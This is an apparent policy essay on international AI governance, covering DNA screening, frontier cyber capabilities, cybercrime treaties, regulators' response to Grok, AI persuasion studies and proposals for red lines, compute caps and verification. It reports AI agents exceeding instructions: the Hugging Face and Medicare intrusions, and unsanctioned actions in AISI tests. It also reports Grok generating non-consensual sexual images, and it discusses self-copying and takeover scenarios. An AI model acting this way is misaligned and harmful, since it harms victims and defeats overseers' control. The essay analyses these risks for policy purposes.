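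UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to have laws that keep biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A committee already reviews states' reports, and it could ask about DNA screening and AI safeguards without waiting for the Convention's working group. The committee cannot punish a state with weak rules, but it could help direct technical assistance to states that lack capacity.

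A new treaty could set exact duties for AI developers, such as safeguards that apply once a model reaches a capability threshold, and could start with the few countries that host leading developers. Some experts support action. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a statement from an international meeting of scientists in London in April 2026, which warned that frontier AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. But a new treaty would take years to negotiate, and governments that oppose inspections under the existing Convention would probably oppose them under a new one. It could also draw diplomats and money away from the OPCW, which already has inspectors and a programme on AI.

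Governments would probably do better to leave the existing bans unchanged and negotiate a narrow agreement on DNA orders. Under it, countries that host suppliers would accept a common screening standard, test each other's software and share reports of refused orders. The agreement would need to include China because it is a large producer and does not belong to the Australia Group. The American policy gives such talks a starting point, since NIST has to write detailed standards before October 2027 and could invite foreign suppliers and regulators to comment on them.

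Biological AI tools would still be largely uncovered. Export controls don't cover tools that are already public, and a treaty couldn't recall them. For future tools, governments that fund the research could require a misuse assessment before publication and restrict access to the few that fail it. Funders in several countries would need to adopt the same condition; otherwise, a team whose funder has looser rules could publish a similar tool.

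## Countering cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation

Cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation require little more than a computer and an internet connection, so governments have no physical point at which to stop them like the one that DNA orders provide for biological attacks. Governments instead have to work through the people who repair software, the police, and the companies that run models and social networks. Almost all governments want less hacking and fraud, but they agree much less about manipulation.

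### What AI can do in a cyberattack

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack that AISI also used to test open-weight models. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

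In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If the February rate held, task length would grow more than 30-fold during a two-year treaty negotiation. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, but governments should still prefer measures they can update without renegotiation.

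The model started with access to these undefended networks, so the results are good evidence of the danger to poorly defended organisations but weak evidence of the danger to a bank with round-the-clock security staff. Many hospitals, small firms and local governments are more like the simulated networks than like such a bank.

### How response teams share vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can use, normally reports it privately to the software's maker or to a national incident response team. The team contacts other makers whose products have the same flaw and agrees with them on a date to publish it, ideally after they have a fix. Warnings carry a colour code maintained by FIRST, the international association of response teams. The code ranges from red (only named recipients may see the warning) to clear (anyone may). An American-funded programme,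 CVE, gives each flaw a number so that teams in different countries know they are discussing the same one.

This system has worked between countries for decades, but it depends heavily on the United States. In April 2025 the American government extended CVE's funding only just before it was due to lapse. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own database of flaws a month later.

Laws also differ on who receives this information. Since September 2026, the EU has given makers of digital products 24 hours to tell a national response team and ENISA about any flaw that attackers are already using. China has given makers 48 hours to tell a government ministry about flaws since 2021. It also forbids people to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore warn Microsoft but not Germany's response team. Critics of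 both laws worry that governments could use the early reports for spying.

AI is now finding software flaws faster than people can repair them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that organisations using Mythos found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month. Some of the software everyone relies on is the work of a few volunteers, so governments could help more by paying for repairs than for more searches.

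Joint guidance is easier to agree on. In November 2023 British and American agencies published guidelines on building secure AI systems. Agencies from 16 other countries endorsed the guidelines, which are voluntary. Organisations protect themselves from AI attackers mostly by following older advice to install updates, limit access and keep logs.

The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States launched in 2021, has 76 member countries and organisations. NewsBreak's *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative keeping up with ransomware?* points out that the initiative's October 2026 summit in Singapore, unlike earlier summits, ended without a published joint statement. Members may have agreed on more in private, but outsiders can't hold them to unpublished commitments.

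### Which defenders get the strongest models

A model that can find security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, for defensive use only. Britain's institute had also tested it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that when POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and that agency had not been able to test the model.

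ENISA had to wait until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access the company might gain to EU systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. In June an American export order shut ENISA out. Some early testers, such as Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to the preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

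Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but that the EU did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The case for giving few users access to the model is that each additional user creates another opportunity to steal or misuse it, and that a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous in itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is interested in supplying governments allied with the United States, but has warned against undemocratic uses.

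Organisations everywhere run much the same software, so those without access have to defend it too. Glasswing members may now share what they find with outside security teams, regulators and the maintainers of open-source software. This helps protect common products, but not a system that only one government uses, such as the Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June. A government without access could ask a partner to test such a system, but would have to reveal its weak points to a foreign state.

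Delay also shortens the head start that early access gives defenders. ENISA got access to the preview five months after Anthropic announced it, and open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months. If that lag holds, attackers could have a similar model at about the same time as Europe's defenders. Governments would do better to settle the terms of access before a developer announces the next such model.

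### Two cybercrime treaties

Police investigating a cyberattack often need evidence from a company in another country. Getting it under older arrangements can take months or years, while the criminals move their money and destroy their servers, according to *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post.

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the main cybercrime treaty in use. Its parties must outlaw hacking, computer fraud and child sexual abuse material. They must also be able to preserve data quickly for each other and keep a 24-hour contact point. In June 2026 the convention had 82 parties, and 13 other states had been invited to join, including Kenya, Mexico and South Korea, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions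 to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

A newer protocol to the Convention would let investigators ask a foreign company directly who owns an account. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by June only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it.

Russia and China have never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead and wanted it to cover "extremism" and discrediting the authorities. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, mostly covers hacking, fraud and sexual offences, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) notes that the treaty also has a network of contact points and a procedure for preserving data quickly.

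*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the UN Convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Germany, Canada, India and Indonesia signed between June and September. The United States has not signed. The treaty's main practical benefit could be that its signatories include Cambodia and Laos, which host many online scam centres and are outside the Budapest Convention.

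The first ratifications are less useful than they look because Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam attached reservations, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar does not consider itself bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It may still punish such acts under its own law, but other countries couldn't rely on the treaty to get its help in such cases.

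Human rights groups object mainly to how widely governments could use the Convention to gather evidence. Governments can request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. In some countries, such crimes include criticism of the government or same-sex relationships. EFF, an American digital rights group, lists Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and Microsoft among those that raised concerns about the draft.

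The Convention's defenders point out that a government may refuse to help if the act is legal in its own country, or if it believes the request is meant to punish somebody's political opinions. But the government that receives the request decides whether to refuse, so these protections would help a dissident whose messages are stored in Norway much more than one whose messages are stored in a dictatorship allied with the requesting government.

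Outside scrutiny could help, but in January 2026 governments failed to agree on what part non-governmental groups may play in the treaty's meetings. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Such a restriction would make it very hard for these groups to report a country's abuses.

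Anjum and Abdalla also point out that the Convention is technologically neutral, so fraud committed with AI still counts as fraud. However, both treaties cover only intentional acts, so they probably would not cover an intrusion that no human intended, such as the one at Hugging Face in July.

### Policing fraud and sexual images

Interpol and Europol help national police forces work together, but their staff don't make arrests. Interpol connects the police of 196 countries through a secure network, circulates notices about wanted people and helps stop suspicious payments. Europol analyses data for EU police forces and coordinates their operations.

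Operation Cumberland is an example of countries coordinating against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man who ran a website where subscribers paid to see such images. His customers were in many countries, so Europol helped to identify them and pass their details to the right police forces. In February 2025 police in 19 countries acted together. Europol reported 273 identified suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices. It also said that the lack of national laws on wholly AI-generated images had made the work exceptionally difficult. Police can't easily search a home over something that is not a crime in their country, so governments have to agree on the offence before their police can cooperate.

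Speed matters more with fraud, because stolen money can pass through several countries within hours. In July 2024 a Singaporean company sent $42.3 million to criminals in Timor-Leste who were posing as a supplier. Police used Interpol's system for stopping payments and recovered most of the money. A voice clone or fake video makes such a deception more convincing but doesn't change how the money moves, so the same system works against fraud that uses them.

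Interpol reported 1,462 arrests and more than $105 million recovered in a 2026 crackdown on cybercrime in Africa. By comparison, Indonesia alone lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025, according to The Jakarta Post. Police also tend to find it easier to arrest the people who send scam messages than those who run the business from a safer country.

### How regulators responded to Grok

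In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that seemed to show children. X and xAI, which developed Grok, belonged to the same American company, but the victims lived all over the world.

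| Date in 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | X | Restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
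| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings under the EU's law on large platforms |
| 3 February | French prosecutors | Searched X's Paris offices with Europol's support |

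These authorities acted separately, without waiting for an international agreement. X changed its service twice within a week, so the pressure probably worked, although nobody can tell which action mattered most. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

The change was incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the second half of January found that it still produced sexualised images in most cases, even when they said the person had not consented. X had also promised to block some images only where they were illegal. People in countries with weak laws therefore had less protection, and an image made in one of those countries could still reach a victim's neighbours, wherever the victim lived.

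Joint action could have added a shared set of test prompts and one demand that applied everywhere, but it might have taken more than two weeks to organise. When a product already in use is causing obvious harm, regulators probably do better to act immediately and compare evidence while they investigate.

The EU has since changed its law to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI-generated intimate images made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban gives EU regulators a clear rule to apply to services like Grok, but it can't stop a person outside the EU from running an open-weight image model at home.

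### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a British study by AISI and the University of Oxford, first published in June 2026 and since revised. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They compared the change in participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

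| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the subjects, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the humans in the first two experiments was measurably better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

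The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to writing at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Short-lived persuasion can still do harm, because a campaign only needs to change minds until polling day, and a fraudster only needs to convince a victim until they send the money.

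The study's participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat. A foreign government would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and the study did not test whether it could. The study is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do in a conversation, but not of how many votes it could change.

### Why agreement on fraud does not extend to manipulation

In a fraud, a victim loses money because of a lie, and courts everywhere can check whether that happened. Manipulation is much harder to define without deciding which opinions people may spread. Suppose a chatbot run from abroad tells people that their government has hidden the death toll of a flood. The government may call this foreign disinformation, while the country where the chatbot runs may call it journalism. Both may be sincere, and the true death toll may be unknown.

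Countries disagreed over what the UN cybercrime treaty should cover. New Zealand, Canada and the United States suggested that it could cover digital fraud and child sexual abuse material. India, China and Indonesia were among those that also wanted to criminalise disinformation or "harmful information", according to the United Nations University. They did not succeed, but the subject has returned in proposals for a supplementary protocol.

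Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. China proposes making it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI, and holding advertising, technical and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft adds extremism and offences involving historical content. Anjum and Abdalla report that the EU and Britain want proof of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences, and that Norway opposes creating an offence where technology doesn't materially change the underlying act. The United States considers the process premature because the Convention is not yet in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

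Broadly criminalising the spread of false information would probably do more harm than good, because the governments keenest to do it are often those that punish people for saying true things. Governments can instead adopt narrower measures that don't require them to agree on what is true.

### Labels, platform duties and shared attribution

Provenance labels record where content came from. A camera or an AI tool can attach a signed record to a file, and some developers also hide a watermark in the image or sound. The EU and China require AI companies to mark AI-generated content. A common technical format would let a platform in Brazil read a label from China or California without any government having to judge the content.

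But a screenshot removes the attached record, and users can switch off the watermark in many open-weight models, so a missing label doesn't prove that a picture is real. Labels are also less effective for text, where AI's power to persuade is best documented. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Labels are more useful against a fake video of a company director or a candidate, which deceives people only if they believe it is genuine.

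The EU goes beyond labelling by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, which can mean removing networks of fake accounts. This duty can work even when content is unlabelled, but it gives regulators influence over what people see. In December 2025 the United States barred entry to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the head of the group that later estimated the number of Grok's images. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. This dispute makes a common transatlantic rule unlikely for now, but platforms could still agree to tell each other about fake accounts.

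Governments can also investigate a foreign influence campaign together and publicly name the state behind it. In June 2024 the United States, Britain and Canada accused Russia of plotting to interfere in Moldova's presidential election that autumn. Naming the state doesn't forbid anyone to speak, and it lets voters know who is behind a message, which matters even if the message is entirely true.

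Publicly naming the government behind a manipulation campaign requires evidence, and much of that evidence is secret. A government may also name only its rivals and ignore the same conduct by its friends. Participating governments can reduce both problems by publishing technical evidence that outsiders can check and by agreeing on a standard of proof before a case arises. AI companies could help, because they can see which accounts used their models to write the messages. The United States has become a less certain partner since April 2025, when it closed the State Department office that tracked foreign manipulation.

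Of these measures, shared attribution needs the least agreement about speech, and a few willing governments can start it without a treaty. Labels need to be adopted by more countries to be useful, but they mainly require technical agreement. Platform duties can have the largest effect but are the hardest for governments to adopt jointly, so governments will probably keep setting them separately.

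## Keeping advanced systems under human control

When an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, there may be no offender for police to arrest, as there is in hacking or fraud. The developer has to prevent such behaviour by training the system carefully, isolating it or not building it. An agreement on loss of control therefore has to restrain companies and governments that could gain by pressing ahead with development, and each of them will want to know what its rivals are doing.

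### What an agreement has to contain

Such an agreement needs a trigger, a required action, a way to verify compliance and a penalty for breaking the rule. For example, governments could agree that a developer must shut down any model that copies itself to an outside computer. Inspectors could check the model's logs for the copying and the shutdown, and a company that hid the copying might lose the right to buy AI chips.

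If the trigger is vague, a developer can always argue that it hasn't been reached. Without verification, a careful developer can't tell whether its rivals are complying, and if violations have no consequence, a rival that gets caught loses nothing.

Companies' own promises usually stop after the first two parts. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, point out that OpenAI's safety framework goes further. It requires OpenAI to stop developing any model with critical cyber abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote that rule, decides when a model has reached the threshold and can change the rule when it likes.

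### How pressing the risk is

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons why he had come to favour slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

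In tests that July, Britain's AI Security Institute also found agents exceeding their instructions. They took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, all in 10 of the 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. Testers can notice behaviour this frequent without running thousands of tests, but the results don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, or whether anybody would have had trouble stopping them.

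Amodei's botnet scenario is a worry rather than a measured forecast. He also has commercial interests on both sides, since slower progress could cost Anthropic sales but could also protect its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had raised its estimate of the risk that its models go out of control, though only from "very low" to "low".

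Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading AI conferences how likely this would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of those who answered, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower.

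Some researchers think such fears distract from present harm. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell were among those who objected that it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored current misuse. Amodei didn't sign it either, and still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

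The critics' argument has held up only in part. AI agents have now attacked other companies, but nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, and the sexualised images Grok produced show that present misuse still needs attention. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, leaves open whether the recent intrusions came from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence across the industry. If negligence was the cause, better isolation of test systems would prevent most such intrusions.

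Governments can act before settling this dispute. Better logs and outside evaluators are worth their cost even if the danger is small or distant. A ban on training stronger models would also delay medical and economic benefits, so justifying one requires a much higher estimate of the risk.

### Proposals from red lines to a halt

A red line is a ban on a particular AI behavior or use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, helped to establish the idea. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing, urged governments to enforce red lines through national rules and international cooperation. One red line would ban AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human oversight.

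The Global Call took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but with only weeks left, no agreement is close. The campaign gives examples of possible bans without endorsing a particular list. These include bans on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and on systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of them.

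The condition about authorisation leaves a large gap, because leading companies are trying to automate AI research and could authorise the kind of self-improvement that Amodei fears.

Many of those companies' employees share his concern. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July, more than 1,000 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Not all the signatories are convinced that pacing would help. A Google employee quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because they thought a plan was better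 than a panicked response to a crisis.

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed.

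In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported Amodei's call. He thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

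The most restrictive proposal is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

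MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban some research. The United States and China would lead the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Because the council would approve surprise inspections by consensus, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies.

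| Proposal | Trigger | Required action | Verification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | Red lines such as self-copying without oversight | Keep systems from crossing them | National rules and international cooperation | Left to governments |
| Global Call, 2025 | Banned uses and behaviours, still to be chosen | Don't develop or deploy the system | Audits by a body modelled on the IAEA | Severe penalties under national law |
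| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations; banned research | Stop | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Sanctions, then measures to disrupt the work |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | None yet | Develop the tools first | Still to be developed | None yet |
| Amodei, 2026 | New frontier models; progress that is too fast | Take time for safety work; keep to speed limits | Embedded evaluators | Left to legislation, alongside existing liability |

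Only the MIRI draft has specific terms for all four parts, and it is the proposal governments are least likely to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Computing power, capability or behaviour

One advantage of a limit on computing power is that developers can estimate how much a model will use before training starts, and inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous model. The thresholds collected in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) differ by a factor of 100,000, from 10^21 operations in Miotti and Wasil's proposal to 10^26 in the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order.

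A low limit would also forbid things that people can already do. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the MIRI limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using the copies they have but couldn't train a replacement. The draft therefore also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

A capability threshold is closer to what governments care about. It would cover a small model that can attack power grids and exempt a large one that can only translate. However, applying it depends on tests, and institutes can get quite different results from the same model. The model must also exist before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting until then is too late for the most dangerous systems, because governments would have to control everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains one.

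Observed behaviour is the easiest trigger to explain to the public, because nobody has to interpret a benchmark score to see that a model has broken out of its test environment. But somebody has to notice the behaviour, and OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. A rule that penalises a company for what it finds gives it a reason not to look, unless the penalty for not looking is larger.

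These triggers work better together. Governments could use computing power to decide which developers must submit to tests, use the results to decide which safeguards those developers need, and require a halt when a model escapes those safeguards. A small model trained by an unmonitored developer could still go undetected.

### What a limit of 10^26 operations lets through

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Ho and colleagues, say the amount needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today would take C ÷ 3ᵗ after t years.

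Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and a model needs 9 × 10^26 operations to train today, nine times the limit. If that requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will be 3 × 10^26 after one year and 10^26 after two, which the agreement permits. To keep the requirement at nine times the limit, governments would have to lower the limit over those two years to about 1.1 × 10^25, close to the EU's current threshold for the most powerful models.

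The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The table includes twofold and fivefold rates, which are illustrations rather than estimates, to show how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | What a run of 10^26 operations achieves after two years, in today's operations | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
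|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Fivefold | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Threefold, plus one jump of 7.2 | 6.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Past trends may not continue, and some abilities may need large training runs no matter how much methods improve. But even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit allows four times as much after two years. An agreement could tighten its limit automatically every year unless the parties vote to stop. The MIRI draft instead lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it.

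The same fall in the computation needed to train a model makes small computers more dangerous. The draft exempts groups of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half speed, they would need about four years to carry out 10^24 operations. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, then after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months.

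Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because, if methods keep improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring wrong and perhaps impossible. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes a ban conceivable, although ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

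### How inspectors could check compliance

Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a developer declares follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, examines both tasks for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It describes six approaches, three technical and three based on people, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

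The first step is to find and count the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. For older chips, governments would have to combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. A count can reveal that a large shipment has disappeared, but it can miss chips that were smuggled or spread over many small sites, and it can't show what any chip is doing. Scher and colleagues think voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

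Inspectors would then visit the data centres. They could attach devices that intercept data passing between chips, or use power meters to estimate how much computing took place and compare it with what the operator declared. Inspectors could add some versions of both to existing equipment. Security features inside the chips could reveal more, but insecure chips might need replacing, and each country would have to trust whoever made the new ones. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

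The third step is to check the training runs that a developer has declared. The developer confidentially hands over a record of its model, data and code, and a trusted computer repeats part of the run to test whether the result is the same. This can expose a false account of how the developer made a model. However, a dishonest developer could design data and code to pass the partial repetition, and the check cannot detect a run at a secret site or show that an accurately declared run was safe.

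Embedded evaluators can notice things that a meter can't record, such as a team skipping a safety test before a deadline. Anthropic has begun working with them. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators also see only the companies that admit them, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

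Whistleblowers can report what a developer has hidden, such as a secret data centre, and interviews with staff may expose contradictions in a false account. Neither method needs new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that both would be critical if governments needed verification soon. Both methods work less well when the team is small and loyal, or when the country imprisons people who talk to foreign inspectors.

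Several imperfect methods can together make cheating risky. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, a violation would escape all three only one time in eight. In practice the failures would often be related, because a state that can falsify its chip records can also intimidate its engineers. The technical methods are worth the investment partly because they don't depend on people being brave enough to report violations.

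### Cheating, entrenchment and secrets

Many opponents of limits expect rivals to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They reply to the worry about cheating that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This is a reasonable answer to secret cheating at the frontier today, but it becomes weaker each year as the computing needed falls.

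It also doesn't cover a government that openly leaves the agreement and uses chips it already owns. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade to rebuild, but they kept the chips so that people could continue using current AI. If a government left, other countries would therefore have little time to respond, and their last resort would be to disrupt its work. Against a nuclear power, that could be more dangerous than the violation. An agreement would probably deter secret cheating better than open withdrawal.

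Another objection is that limits protect whoever is ahead. This applies most clearly to a speed limit, because the gap never closes if everyone advances at the same rate. A fixed cap lets others catch up as far as the cap, but under the MIRI draft the leaders would keep the stronger models they had already trained. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as having the advantage that it need not sacrifice the United States' lead, but a Chinese official would see that as a reason to refuse.

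The draft offers member countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and its preamble promises to preserve the benefits of AI. Such access would help a country that wants to use AI in its hospitals, but not one that wants to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A related fear is that monitoring would strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement they expect perhaps one to ten people to control superintelligence. This argument persuades only those who think superintelligence is near.

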